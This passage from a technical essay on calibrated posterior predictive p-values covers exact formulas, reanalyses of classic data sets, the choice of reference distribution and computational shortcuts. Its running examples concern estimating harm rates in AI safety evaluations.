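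The ranking argument holds even if A is small and each ppp is a rough estimate, provided that the analyst estimates the observed ppp the same way as the others. Random error in the estimates does not affect uniformity when the statistical model is correct, but it makes unusual data sets harder to tell from ordinary ones, so a badly estimated cppp can have the right false-alarm rate but very little power.

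### An exact formula for the normal mean

The normal example from the previous section does not need double simulation. Its ppp depends on the data only through z, the distance between the sample mean and the prior mean θ₀ in standard errors, and it falls steadily as the sample mean moves away in either direction. A simulated data set therefore has a ppp at or below the observed one exactly when its sample mean Ȳ is at least as far from θ₀ as the observed mean ȳ:

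cppp = Pr( n(Ȳ − θ₀)²/σ² ≥ n(ȳ − θ₀)²/σ² ).

In the prior predictive distribution, Ȳ is normal with mean θ₀. Its variance is σ₀² + σ²/n, the prior variance of θ plus the sampling variance of the mean. The left side of the inequality is therefore (1 + nσ₀²/σ²) times the square of a standard normal variable. Such a square has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, written χ²₁. Dividing both sides by the factor in brackets gives the formula of Hjort and colleagues:

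cppp = Pr( χ²₁ ≥ [n(ȳ − θ₀)²/σ²] / [1 + nσ₀²/σ²] ).

Suppose an analyst has 100 measurements, σ and σ₀ are both 1, and the sample mean is 2.5 above the prior mean. Then z is 25, the weight ρ of the data in the posterior is 100/101, and the ppp is about 0.492, which looks ordinary. The ratio in the calibrated formula is 625/101, or about 6.19. A χ²₁ variable exceeds this with probability 0.013, so a sample mean this far from the prior mean would occur about once in 77 data sets.

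The largest possible ppp in this example is 0.502, so the range from perfect agreement to a one-in-77 result covers about one hundredth of the ppp scale. An estimate from 2,000 independent posterior draws has a standard error of about 0.011, which is larger than that range.

The false-alarm rate of 5% here is an average over all the values of θ that the prior allows, weighted by their prior probability. By the formula, the cppp is below 0.05 when the sample mean is more than 1.97 from the prior mean. The check therefore almost never rejects if θ is 1 above the prior mean, but almost always rejects if θ is 2.5 above it, even though the data are still normal with the stated standard deviation.

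More data do not change this. As n grows, the cppp approaches the probability that a standard normal variable is at least |θ − θ₀|/σ₀ away from zero, where θ is the true mean. If the true mean is 2.5 prior standard deviations from the prior mean, the limit is 0.012, close to the value for 100 measurements. Hjort and colleagues interpret |θ − θ₀|/σ₀ as a measure of conflict between the prior and the real data distribution. With this discrepancy, the calibrated check tests whether the prior put θ in roughly the right place, not whether the data are normal.

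### Reanalyses of real data

Hjort and colleagues applied calibration to three real data sets. One was Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, which the textbook tests for asymmetry. The statistical model is a normal distribution with mean μ. The discrepancy is the distance from μ to the 61st-smallest measurement minus the distance from μ to the sixth-smallest. It measures asymmetry in the middle of the data and ignores two extremely low measurements. The ppp is 0.208, and the textbook concluded that chance could easily explain the asymmetry.

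The textbook's prior was so vague that its total probability was infinite, and nobody can draw parameters from such a prior. Hjort and colleagues therefore replaced it with a series of proper priors centered on μ = 30. The strength of each prior, c, is roughly the number of earlier measurements that would carry the same information. They used 2,000 simulated data sets for each prior and 2,000 draws for each data set. These are some of the results:

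| Prior strength c | ppp | cppp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.216 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.218 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 0.228 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 0.249 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.280 | 0.146 |
| 20 | 0.333 | 0.227 |
| 50 | 0.470 | 0.466 |
| 100 | 0.588 | 0.619 |

For the weakest priors, a ppp of about 0.22 becomes a cppp of about 0.07. Hjort and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry is borderline surprising. Paganin and de Valpine (2023), in *Computational methods for fast Bayesian model assessment via calibrated posterior p-values*, kept the vague prior and simulated their reference data from the posterior predictive distribution. Using 1,000 simulated data sets, they obtained a cppp of 0.055, fairly close to the 0.07 above. The standard error is about 0.007, so the true value could be on either side of 0.05.

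None of these calibrated values falls below 0.05, so an analyst using that cut-off would keep the normal distribution either way. Hjort and colleagues add that a classical test rejects normality at the 3% level. But its statistic compares the distance between the sixth and 61st measurements with the overall spread, so it measures the width of the middle of the data and offers little evidence of asymmetry.

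The values in the table rise with c partly because a stronger prior pulls μ toward 30, above the sample mean of about 26. Raising μ shortens the upper distance and lengthens the lower one, which reduces the observed discrepancy. The gap between the ppp and the cppp also shrinks, because a stronger prior makes the posterior depend less on the data.

Calibration had a larger effect in an example using data on European dippers, a species of bird. Researchers released marked birds each year from 1981 to 1986 and recorded how many they recaptured in each later year. Brooks, Catchpole and Morgan (2000), in *Bayesian Animal Survival Estimation*, analysed these data with several models, and Hjort and colleagues re-examined two of those models. The larger model has twelve parameters, a survival probability and a capture probability for each of six years. The smaller model has two, because it assumes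 that both probabilities are the same every year. All the parameters have uniform priors. The discrepancy is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the observed and expected recapture counts.

The ppp was 0.075 for the larger statistical model and 0.060 for the smaller one. Both would pass a cut-off of 0.05, and the larger one appears to fit slightly better. Hjort and colleagues then simulated 500 data sets from each. Only one of the 500 from the larger statistical model had a ppp below 0.075, which gives a cppp of 0.002. For the smaller one, 11 of the 500 were below 0.060, which gives a cppp of 0.022. Both would fail the same cut-off on their cppp, and the smaller one now appears to fit better.

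The order changes because the ppp values cluster more tightly for the larger statistical model. Their standard deviation is 0.172, compared with 0.257 for the smaller model and 0.289 for a uniform distribution. The larger model's twelve parameters can adapt to almost any data set it generates, so a low ppp is rarer. A ppp of 0.075 from the larger model is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than 0.060 from the smaller one.

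The value of 0.002 is imprecise because it rests on a single count out of 500, but the reversal is fairly secure. If both statistical models had the same cppp, a split at least as uneven as 1 to 11 would occur less than 1% of the time. Paganin and de Valpine also found the reversal, getting 0.01 for the larger statistical model and 0.044 for the smaller one with 1,000 data sets for each, again simulated from the posterior predictive distribution. A cppp is a rank among simulated ppp values and does not give the probability of the data, so it does not support Hjort and colleagues' description of the dipper data as much less likely under the larger statistical model.

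In the speed skating regression, calibration made a value look more unusual but didn't change the decision. Hjort and colleagues predicted each skater's time in the last race of the 2005 World Sprint Championships from that skater's times in the three earlier races. Their prior, based on their own knowledge of the sport, carried about as much information as six extra skaters. They excluded skaters who had fallen, been disqualified or been injured, which left 27. The discrepancy was the sum of squared differences between the fitted and true average times, divided by the error variance.

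The ppp was 0.444, which seems close to the center of the scale. The cppp was 0.135, so only about one data set in seven would have a ppp that low. Hjort and colleagues found no conflict between the prior and the data. They had proved that the distribution of the ppp in this case depends only on a chi-squared variable, so they drew a million values of that variable instead of refitting the regression to simulated data.

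The reanalyses show that calibration can change a conclusion, but not that the new conclusion is correct, because nobody knows the true statistical model for any of these data sets. Paganin and de Valpine provide one case with a known answer, in which they simulated recapture data from the twelve-parameter statistical model and then checked that same model. The cppp was 0.23, so the model would correctly pass a 0.05 cut-off.

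### Calibration changes only the scale

Within one check, a data set with a lower ppp than another also has a lower or equal cppp, because G never decreases. Calibration changed the order of the dipper results only because they came from two statistical models with different functions G.

Every cut-off for the cppp is therefore equivalent to some cut-off for the ppp. In the normal example with 100 measurements, rejecting when the cppp is below 0.05 is the same as rejecting when the ppp is below about 0.4955. With ten measurements and σ = 1, the equivalent ppp cut-off is 0.074 for a prior standard deviation of 0.1, 0.458 for 1, and 0.498 for 5. Calibration finds the right cut-off for each case, but an analyst who already knew it could make the same decisions with the uncalibrated ppp.

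Calibrating the cut-off can still make an otherwise useless check useful. With 100 measurements, a ppp cut-off of 0.05 would almost never reject, even if the sample mean were 2.5 prior standard deviations from its expected value. The calibrated cut-off rejects in that case, using information that was already in the ppp but only in its third decimal place.

Calibration cannot help if the discrepancy does not respond to the defect. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example that uses the sample mean as the discrepancy to check a normal statistical model with an unknown mean. In large samples, the ppp approaches one half whether the data are normal or come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The paper then shows that the cppp is uniform in both cases, so a 0.05 cut-off rejects the statistical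 model 5% of the time whether it is right or wrong.

Their derivation assumes that the prior has almost no influence, which makes every exact ppp one half. The estimated values then differ only through random simulation error, so their ranks are uniform whatever the data. The result is less extreme with an informative prior and exact ppp values. Suppose the discrepancy is the squared distance from the normal example, and a large sample comes from a standard Cauchy distribution centered on the prior mean. The cppp falls below 0.05 about 30% of the time if the prior standard deviation is 1, but only 0.3% of the time if it is 100. The check rejects when the sample mean is far from the prior mean, so its power depends on the width of the prior, and it does not measure the tails directly.

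Moran and colleagues also simulated a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients. With a very wide prior, such a regression can fit the random errors in the data, which makes its coefficient estimates poor. The discrepancy was the average squared error relative to its expected size. The ppp stayed near one half however wide the prior was. Calibration spread the values out, but neither form of calibration they tried rejected the regression when the prior was wide. An overfitted regression matches its own data closely, so a discrepancy computed only from those data shows little misfit.

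The model that gives each of the 20 prompt families its own harm rate is a similar case. Under its uniform prior, about half of all runs should end in harm, but only 10 of the 1,000 did. Calibrating the ppp of 0.58 for the largest family count does not reveal this conflict. In about 8% of the data sets that the prior generates, one family has 50 harmful runs and no other family has more than 46. The ppp for those data sets is usually about 0.52, below the observed 0.58, so the cppp of the real data is at least roughly 0.08 and passes the 0.05 cut-off.

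A different discrepancy reveals the conflict. In the real data, 19 families had no harmful runs. Under the fitted statistical model, each of these families has about a 50% chance of having none in a replication, so the ppp for the number of families with no harmful runs is about 2 in a million. The cppp is at most twice that, so the analyst can reject the model without double simulation. Hjort and colleagues expect any given discrepancy to miss some defects, and recommend designing special discrepancies for the defects that matter most.

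## Which simulated data should the calibration use?

The claim that a cppp is "uniform under the model" is incomplete until the analyst names the reference distribution, which is the distribution that supplies the simulated data sets. A statistical model with an unknown parameter θ describes many distributions of data, one for each value of θ, and the ppp can behave differently under each of them. For a fixed θ, write

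G_θ(u) = Pr(ppp(Y) ≤ u | θ).

As Paganin and de Valpine note, an analyst who knew the true θ could simulate data from that value alone, and the calibration would be perfect. Because nobody knows it, calibration averages G_θ over some distribution w(θ):

cppp = ∫ G_θ(ppp(y_obs)) w(θ) dθ.

The reference distribution is the prior predictive distribution when w is the prior, as in the previous section, and the posterior predictive distribution when w is the posterior. The analyst can also choose w to be a separate distribution for θ that is not used in fitting. The choice of w changes only the source of the parameter values in step 2 of the double simulation algorithm.

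### Uniform on average or at every parameter value

*Enhancing the performance of a posterior predictive check* (Berkhof, van Mechelen and Gelman, 2004) describes two ways that statisticians studying the ppp have imagined repeated data sets. Meng drew a new θ from the prior for each study, so a p-value that is uniform under this scheme has the right false-alarm rate on average over the prior. Robins and colleagues kept one true θ fixed across studies, so a p-value that is uniform under their scheme has the right rate at the true value, whatever that value is.

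A p-value that is uniform at every θ is also uniform on average, because if Pr(p ≤ α | θ) equals α for every θ, its average over any proper prior is also α. The converse fails in the normal example, where the rejection rate averages 5% even though the check almost never rejects at some values of θ and almost always rejects at others.

Suppose testers expect an AI system to have a harm rate of about 1% and express this with a Beta(1, 99) prior. They run it 1,000 times, fit one shared harm rate, and use the total number of harmful runs as the discrepancy. The ppp falls as the total rises, so the cppp is the prior predictive probability of a total at least as large as the observed one. It drops below 0.05 at 32 harmful runs. In every row of this table the runs really are independent with one shared harm rate:

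| True harm rate | Probability that the calibrated check rejects |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000002% |
| 2% | 0.8% |
| 3% | 38% |
| 4% | 92% |

The rejection rate averaged over the prior is 4.7%, which is below 5% only because totals are whole numbers. But no AI system in the table has a rate near 5%. The check mostly rejects when the harm rate is above 3%, and the prior probability of a harm rate that high is 4.9%.

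Whether the average is enough depends on why the analyst chose the prior. Bayarri and Castellanos accept that a Bayesian who chose it to express real beliefs could be satisfied with the average. Shen (2025), in *Asymptotic well-calibration of the posterior predictive p-value*, considers analysts who choose a weak prior for convenience. Such a prior doesn't describe a population that anyone believes in, so these analysts have reason to want the right false-alarm rate at every plausible θ. That is rarely possible exactly, so Shen settles for p-values that approach uniformity as the sample grows.

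### Priors that produce absurd data

Calibration against the prior predictive distribution requires a proper prior. Hjort and colleagues argue that the prior should also be "reasonable", meaning that it makes sense to sample from it.

Their example of an unreasonable prior comes from the 1996 paper by Gelman, Meng and Stern. The parameters are the probabilities of dying in each of 30 successive years of life, up to age 65, for people alive at the start of that year. The prior is uniform over all sequences of 30 probabilities that rise with age and curve upward. The allowed sequences that end at or below one half are exactly the allowed sequences with every probability halved, so they occupy 1/2³⁰ of the total volume. These seemingly harmless restrictions therefore give a prior probability slightly below one in a billion that the risk of dying at 65 is less than one half, whereas the real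 risk is probably below 10%. In data sets simulated from this prior, very few people reach 60.

An analyst can still fit the statistical model with this prior, because data on real deaths can outweigh it. But those data don't correct the prior when the analyst uses it to simulate data for calibration. The cppp would then rank the observed ppp among values from populations that could not exist, and a rank of 2% or 60% would not measure how surprising the real data are.

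Paganin and de Valpine have the same concern about vague priors in general. A vague prior covers a very wide range of θ, and the ppp may be distributed quite differently over most of that range than it is near the true value. Van Kollenburg, Mulder and Vermunt (2017), in *Posterior calibration of posterior predictive p-values*, also object that calibration with the prior is very sensitive to the choice of prior. Both groups therefore simulate from the posterior predictive distribution instead.

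### The dispute over the posterior predictive distribution

The posterior is an appealing source of parameter values because it is usually proper even when the prior is not, and it concentrates on values that could have produced the observed data. Moran and colleagues trace this form of calibration to Robins and colleagues in 2000. Paganin and de Valpine compare it to a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the estimated parameters because the true ones are unknown.

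Hjort and colleagues considered simulating the calibration data from the posterior predictive distribution, but rejected it because it uses the data again. In their normal example, a simulated data set counts as at least as surprising as the real one if its mean is at least as far from the prior mean θ₀ as the observed mean ȳ is. Under the posterior predictive distribution, the simulated mean is normal with mean θ₀ + ρ(ȳ − θ₀), which moves with the observed mean, and variance (1 + ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the weight of the data in the posterior.

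Suppose ten measurements with σ = 1 have a sample mean of 3, and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sample mean is 2.9 standard deviations from the center of the prior predictive distribution, and the cppp is 0.004. The posterior predictive distribution centers the simulated means on 2.73, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so 27% of them are 3 or more and the posterior-calibrated value is 0.27. This value does not fall below 0.05 until the sample mean reaches 7.9, more than seven prior predictive standard deviations from its expected value. Hjort and colleagues conclude that an analyst using this calibration "would scarcely ever be surprised". The problem gets worse with more data, because for any fixed sample mean other than the prior mean θ₀, the calibrated value approaches one half as n grows.

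Van Kollenburg and colleagues nevertheless report that posterior-calibrated values are uniform when the statistical model is correct. They used the method to test whether two yes-or-no variables are independent, check linear regressions for misfit when the data contain outliers, and assess latent class models, which explain patterns of answers by sorting people into unobserved groups.

The definition of the posterior-calibrated value shows how both findings can be right. It is the posterior probability that a replicated data set has a ppp no larger than the observed one:

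Pr( ppp(Y_rep) ≤ ppp(y_obs) | y_obs ).

This is itself a posterior predictive p-value, with −ppp(y) as its test statistic, so Meng's theorem applies to it. If the prior is proper and there are no ties, it can cluster around one half, as the original ppp did. It is exactly uniform if ppp(Y) has the same distribution for every θ.

In the normal example, that distribution changes greatly with θ. At a sample mean of 3, the 95% posterior interval for θ runs from 2.14 to 3.32. The probability of a ppp as low as the observed one is 0.003 at the bottom of this interval and 0.84 at the top. Posterior calibration averages over these very different probabilities. Paganin and de Valpine say their own method should be fairly accurate as long as this probability does not vary strongly over the values of θ that are likely under the posterior.

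The problems that van Kollenburg and colleagues study appear to come closer to meeting this condition. A model of two independent yes-or-no variables has two parameters, the proportion of yes answers for each. In large samples, the usual chi-squared statistic for association has nearly the same distribution whatever those proportions are. In a linear regression, the largest residual divided by the estimated error size has a distribution that does not depend on the coefficients or the error variance. Latent class models are less clear-cut, since their parameters determine how strongly the answers depend on one another. The uniformity that van Kollenburg and colleagues report is therefore credible for discrepancies of these kinds, but the normal example shows that the method does not always produce it.

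Newcomb's measurements of the speed of light meet the condition exactly. The textbook's vague prior is uniform for the mean and for the logarithm of the standard deviation. If an analyst shifts all the measurements or multiplies them by a positive constant, the posterior shifts or scales with them, and the observed and replicated discrepancies change by the same factor, so the ppp stays the same. Its distribution is therefore identical for every mean and standard deviation, and simulating from the posterior gives the same answer as simulating from any single pair of values, apart from simulation error. The cppp, which Paganin and de Valpine estimated at 0.055, thus has a uniform distribution at every parameter value, and the improper prior does no harm.

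The dipper data fall in between. Posterior calibration gave higher values than prior calibration for both statistical models, as expected from Meng's theorem, but all four values were below 0.05.

If the distribution of a statistic hardly depends on θ, it matters little how the analyst removes θ from the calculation, but otherwise the choice is crucial (CBMS-MUM lecture slides, 2012). Robins and colleagues found that, for test statistics that become normal in large samples, the uncalibrated ppp becomes uniform if the statistic's limiting mean is the same for every θ. At the other extreme, if the statistic is perfectly correlated with the posterior mean of the parameters, the ppp goes to one half whether the statistical model is right or wrong. Moran and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell where a given discrepancy falls between these extremes. An analyst can find out by simulating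 data sets from several values of θ across the posterior and comparing the resulting distributions of the ppp. If they differ greatly, posterior calibration is unreliable.

### A separate prior for calibration

Hjort and colleagues suggest a way to keep a vague prior for fitting without simulating absurd data. The analyst uses one prior to compute every ppp and another, the "what if" prior, to generate the simulated data sets. In the survival example, they would keep the original prior for fitting but restrict the risk of dying at 65 to between 3% and 7% for the simulations.

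Hjort and colleagues give two reasons not to use that range for the whole analysis, even if it seems realistic. The analyst may want to keep subjective information out of the estimates while still using it to test whether the statistical model is reasonable. The narrow range could also be wrong, and an analyst who fits the model with a vague prior can see this from the data. For calibration, they prefer to err toward a narrow prior so that the simulated data sets remain realistic.

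The proof of uniformity still holds, with the average now taken over the calibration prior. The shortcut from the previous section no longer works, because Meng's bound, which implies that the cppp is at most twice the ppp, assumes that θ comes from the prior used for fitting. With a separate calibration prior, a ppp of 0.02 may be common, so the analyst has to run the simulations even when the ppp is very low. The shortcut also fails for posterior calibration, for the same reason.

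### Ranking the average discrepancy instead

Gåsemyr and Scheel (2019), in *Alternatives to post-processing posterior predictive p-values*, keep the prior predictive distribution as the reference but question whether the analyst needs the ppp at all. They propose using the posterior average of the discrepancy,

E[ D(y, θ) | y ],

as the test statistic, and ranking its observed value among values from simulated data sets. This is simpler because the analyst no longer has to replicate each simulated data set. In the normal example the average is ρ + (1 − ρ)²z², where z is the distance of the sample mean from the prior mean in standard errors. It rises with that distance, just as the ppp falls, so the result is identical to the cppp. When the discrepancy does not involve θ, the proposal reduces to Box's prior predictive p-value.

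The proposal still needs a large posterior sample for every simulated data set and a prior that makes sense to sample from. Gåsemyr and Scheel therefore also look for conflict measures that match a given discrepancy. A conflict measure compares two distributions for the same parameter, each based on a different source of information. In the example with 20 prompt families, one distribution for the affected family's harm rate could come from its own 50 runs, with a mean of about 21%, and the other from the remaining 950 runs, with a mean of about 0.1%. The two barely overlap, so samples from just these two distributions are enough to reveal the conflict. Conflict measures also work with non-informative priors, but the analyst must identify a parameter on which the two sources could conflict and find a measure that corresponds to the discrepancy of interest.

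### Choosing a reference for harm rates

A uniform prior between 0 and 1 is a common default for a harm rate. It is much less sensible for simulating evaluations than for estimating the rate from many runs, where it can have little effect on the estimate. Half of the simulated AI systems would cause harm in more than 50% of runs, and 99% would cause harm in more than 1%. Only about one simulated evaluation in 90 would have 10 or fewer harmful runs.

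The effect is easiest to see when the discrepancy is the total number of harmful runs. The table shows calibrated values for three possible results, all fitted with the uniform prior. For each result, only the source of the simulated harm rates changes.

| Harmful runs in 1,000 | Uniform prior | Posterior | Beta(1, 99) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
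| 100 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.00005 |

With the uniform prior, 100 harmful runs look unusually low because most simulated AI systems produce far more. With the posterior, the calibrated value equals the original ppp, so the extra simulation adds nothing. Only calibration with the Beta(1, 99) prior shows that 100 harmful runs are far more than testers expected. As in the earlier case of 600 harmful runs, the testers' expectation may have been wrong or the labels faulty, and the fitted estimate may still be good.

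The choice of simulated data matters less for discrepancies that measure how harm is distributed over prompt families. If all runs share one harm rate, then for a given total number of harmful runs, every assignment of the harmful labels to the 1,000 runs is equally likely, so the rate can affect such a discrepancy only through the total. If the discrepancy adjusts for that total and each family has a moderate number of harmful runs, posterior calibration should therefore give p-values that are close to uniform at the true rate.

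This does not work when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 37% of evaluations with 1,000 runs have no harmful run and another 37% have exactly one, so neither group can show clustering. Only 2.3% of evaluations have two or more harmful runs in the same family. In the others, the ppp for the largest family count is at least 0.75. Any ppp cut-off below 0.75 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 2.3% at this harm rate, whichever reference distribution the analyst used to set it.

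For totals and other discrepancies that closely follow the harm rate, a separate calibration prior is the most defensible choice if testers fix it before seeing the results. Earlier evaluations of similar AI systems could supply it. The prior should not be too narrow, because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A prior spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 10% would put a third of the simulated AI systems in each factor of ten, whereas the uniform prior gives 90% of them harm rates above 10%. Testers would have to publish this prior with the pass threshold, since widening it can turn a failing value into a passing one.

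## How much computation does the calibration need?

Calibration takes computer time because analysts must refit the statistical model to each simulated evaluation, but it needs no further runs of the AI system. If the posterior has a formula, as it does for one harm rate with a uniform prior, a refit takes almost no time. Hierarchical models usually have no such formula, so analysts fit them by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. One such fit can take hours or days, and double simulation repeats it hundreds of times.

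In *Computational methods and software* (2023), Sally Paganin remarks of calibration that "no-one really does this". The likely reason is computing time. Paganin and de Valpine report that a single fit of the larger statistical model to the dipper data, with 10,000 draws, took 50 seconds. Refitting it at the same length to 1,000 simulated data sets would take about 14 hours. If one fit took an hour, the refits would take one processor about six weeks.

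Under prior calibration, Meng's bound lets the analyst skip the computation when the ppp is below 0.025. Meng proved the bound for the exact ppp. Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, prove that it also limits false alarms for an estimate from any finite number of independent replications, if the discrepancy depends on the data alone and the analyst adds one to both the count and the number of replications. Forty replications are then enough to produce a value below 0.025. The shortcut fails when the simulated data come from the posterior predictive distribution. In a conference poster by Paganin and de Valpine (2021), a ppp of 0.04 becomes 0.15 after calibration.

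### Short chains from a known starting point

Paganin and de Valpine save time by running a much shorter chain for each simulated data set than for the real one.

1. Run one long chain on the real data and compute the ppp.
2. Choose B widely spaced draws from this chain, and simulate a data set from each.
3. For each simulated data set, start a short chain at the parameter value that generated it, and estimate its ppp from A draws.
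4. Estimate the cppp as the share of these ppp values that are at or below the observed one.

A chain that starts at an arbitrary value needs a burn-in, an initial stretch that the analyst discards because the chain has not yet reached the plausible values. Starting at the θ that generated the data makes burn-in unnecessary. The argument is exact with prior calibration, because if θ comes from the prior and the data come from the statistical model at that θ, then θ is already a correct draw from the posterior for those data. Paganin and de Valpine instead take θ from the posterior for the real data, so the starting value is only approximately a draw from the posterior for the generated data, but it lies in the region of plausible values.

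The total computation is roughly proportional to A × B, so the analyst has to divide a fixed amount between draws and data sets. Paganin and de Valpine studied this division without fitting models, by assuming a distribution for the simulated ppp values. They used Beta(2, 2), which is symmetric around one half, and skewed distributions such as Beta(4, 2). Let F be the probability that the estimated ppp of a simulated data set is at or below the observed ppp. The estimated cppp then has mean F and standard error √(F(1 − F)/B), and F has a formula if the draws are independent. The table applies these formulas to Beta(2, 2) with 5,000 draws in total and a true cppp of 0.05.

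| Draws per data set (A) | Data sets (B) | Average estimate of the cppp | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.051 | 0.069 |

With only 10 draws, the estimate is on average twice the true value. Random error in the simulated ppp values pushes more ordinary data sets below the observed ppp than extreme ones above it, because ordinary data sets are more common. With 500 draws the bias almost disappears, but ten data sets are far too few to estimate a share of 5%.

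Paganin and de Valpine recommend 50 to 200 effective draws per data set, with any further computation used for more data sets. The number of effective draws is the number of independent draws that would be equally informative, which is smaller than the length of the chain because successive MCMC draws resemble each other. In the larger dipper model, 500 draws were as informative as about 120 independent ones. Paganin and de Valpine suggest starting with 50 to 100 data sets and adding more if the result is unclear, and they found that more than 1,000 are rarely of interest. For a cppp close to 0.01 or 0.05, they advise using more draws per data set as well.

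The savings are greatest when the statistical model fits well. If the estimated cppp is 0.4 with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 0.5, the analyst can accept the statistical model without a more precise estimate. Paganin and de Valpine tested the correct statistical model on simulated recapture data and found a cppp of 0.23. A budget of 5,000 draws was enough to accept the model and took 21 seconds. They estimate that full-length chains for 1,000 data sets would have taken 11.5 hours.

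An analyst who stops early needs a reliable standard error, which depends partly on the autocorrelation of the draws in each short chain. Short chains give poor estimates of this autocorrelation, so Paganin and de Valpine estimate it from the long chain. At each draw of the long chain, they record the replicated discrepancy minus the observed one. If a simulated data set has an estimated ppp of 0.3, they find the cut-off that 30% of these differences fall below, and measure the autocorrelation of the sequence that records whether each difference is below it. They then assume that the short chain has the same autocorrelation. They call this a transfer estimate and describe it as a heuristic.

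The resulting intervals account for random error but not for bias. For the larger dipper model, Paganin and de Valpine repeated the whole procedure 500 times with 1,000 data sets and 50 draws for each, equivalent to only 13 effective draws. Their preferred 95% interval never contained the true cppp. When they used the same total number of draws but split them across 500 data sets, with 100 draws for each, the interval contained the true value 96% of the time. Adding data sets without adding draws for each one can therefore narrow the interval around a biased estimate.

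Their code runs in NIMBLE, R-based software for hierarchical models. A newer package from the same developers, nimble-dev's *cppp*, also accepts a sampler written in R and, according to its documentation, will support other software later. The documentation still has gaps, so evaluators who work in Stan may have to write part of the procedure themselves.

### Precision near a pass threshold

The advice to stop at about 1,000 data sets is less suitable for a fixed pass threshold. The estimated cppp is a proportion of B simulated data sets, so it has sampling error even if every ppp is exact. At a true cppp of 0.05, its standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/B), which is 0.022 for 100 data sets and 0.007 for 1,000. Reducing it to 0.002 takes about 12,000 data sets.

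Suppose the true cppp is 0.04 and the pass threshold is 0.05. The evaluation should fail, but the estimate reaches 0.05, and the evaluation passes, about 37% of the time with 100 simulated data sets and about 7% of the time with 1,000. Paganin and de Valpine's estimate of 0.055 for Newcomb's data used 1,000 data sets with 1,000 draws each. If 0.055 is the true value, separating it from 0.05 by two standard errors would take about 8,300 data sets.

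This uncertainty does not raise the false-alarm rate under prior calibration, because the ranking argument holds for any number of simulated data sets. With only 19 simulated data sets, an analyst who rejects when the observed ppp is the lowest of the 20 values has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, apart from ties. But two evaluators with identical results and statistical models can reach opposite decisions because their simulations differ. Evaluators would need to fix the number of data sets and the random seed in advance, so that a developer whose evaluation narrowly failed could not rerun the simulation until it passed.

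Twelve thousand refits are often feasible with short chains. Based on Paganin and de Valpine's timings, that many refits of the larger dipper model, with 500 draws each, would take a little over eight hours on one processor. The refits do not depend on one another, so analysts can divide them among many processors.

### When the ppp values cluster tightly

The Beta distributions behind the advice are wide. The standard deviation of Beta(2, 2) is 0.22 and that of Beta(4, 2) is 0.18, whereas 200 independent draws estimate a ppp near one half with a standard error of 0.035. The error is then small compared with the differences between data sets. In the normal example it is not. An approximation by Hjort and colleagues for large n gives

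ppp ≈ ½ + (σ²/σ₀²)(1 − M²)/(2πn),

where M is the distance of the sample mean from the prior mean in prior predictive standard deviations. If the statistical model is correct, M is a standard normal variable and M² has a standard deviation of √2. With 100 measurements and σ = σ₀ = 1, the standard deviation of the ppp is therefore about 0.0023. The error from 200 draws is about 16 times as large. Reducing it to 0.0005 would take a million draws for every data set.

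Noise of this size reduces power but does not change the false-alarm rate if the analyst estimates the observed ppp in the same way as the simulated ones. With prior calibration, this means running a short chain for the real data too, starting from a draw from the long chain. The earlier sample mean of 2.5 has an exact cppp of 0.013. The table shows how often a 0.05 cut-off would reject it, assuming independent draws and enough simulated data sets to locate the cut-off precisely.

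| Draws per data set | Standard error of each ppp | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.035 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | about 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | nearly 100% |

With 200 draws, the check rejects this unusual data set hardly more often than the 5% rate for data from a correct statistical model.

Paganin and de Valpine's procedure uses a long chain for the real data and short chains for the simulated data sets. Suppose an analyst applies it to the sample mean of 2.5, with the prior predictive distribution as the reference. The long chain correctly gives a ppp of 0.492. The 200-draw estimates for the simulated data sets scatter around one half with a standard deviation of 0.035, and about 42% of them fall at or below 0.492. The estimated cppp is therefore about 0.42 instead of 0.013. With 100 simulated data sets, the 95% interval would run from about 0.32 to 0.51. That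 looks like a clear pass, and Paganin and de Valpine consider a rough estimate sufficient for clear passes. More data sets would only narrow the interval around 0.42. Calibration done this way almost never rejects, just like a 0.05 cut-off on the uncalibrated ppp.

Analysts can detect the problem by comparing the spread of the simulated ppp values with the spread that random error alone would produce. For ppp values near one half, that error has a spread of about 0.5/√A, where A is the number of effective draws. If the two spreads are similar, the estimates contain almost no information about the data sets. Keeping the error below a fifth of the true spread s takes about 6.25/s² effective draws. The Beta(2, 2) distribution needs 125 and the larger dipper model about 210, close to the recommended range. The speed skating regression, whose ppp values cluster more tightly, needs roughly 2,500.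 The normal example with 100 measurements needs 1.2 million, and because s shrinks in proportion to 1/n, ten times as many measurements would require a hundred times as many draws.

### Replacing random draws with calculation

Hjort and colleagues recommend looking for a formula for the ppp, or at least for the distribution of the replicated discrepancy. The second option works because, as Cademartori notes, the ppp is a posterior average of p-values. In the normal example, the replicated discrepancy has a chi-squared distribution whatever θ is. The analyst can therefore compute the exact probability that the replicated discrepancy exceeds the observed one for each posterior draw, without simulating a replication, and average these probabilities over the draws.

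The improvement is modest in this example: for an error of 0.0005, the analyst needs about 330,000 draws instead of a million. When the ppp is near one half, a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of 1/4, while the exact probabilities are spread almost uniformly between 0 and 1 and have a variance of about 1/12. The remaining error comes from drawing θ at random.

Numerical integration removes that error too when the statistical model has only one or two parameters. In the example with 20 prompt families and one shared harm rate, the probability that the largest family count is at least c, for a given harm rate θ, is

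1 − Pr(X ≤ c − 1)²⁰,

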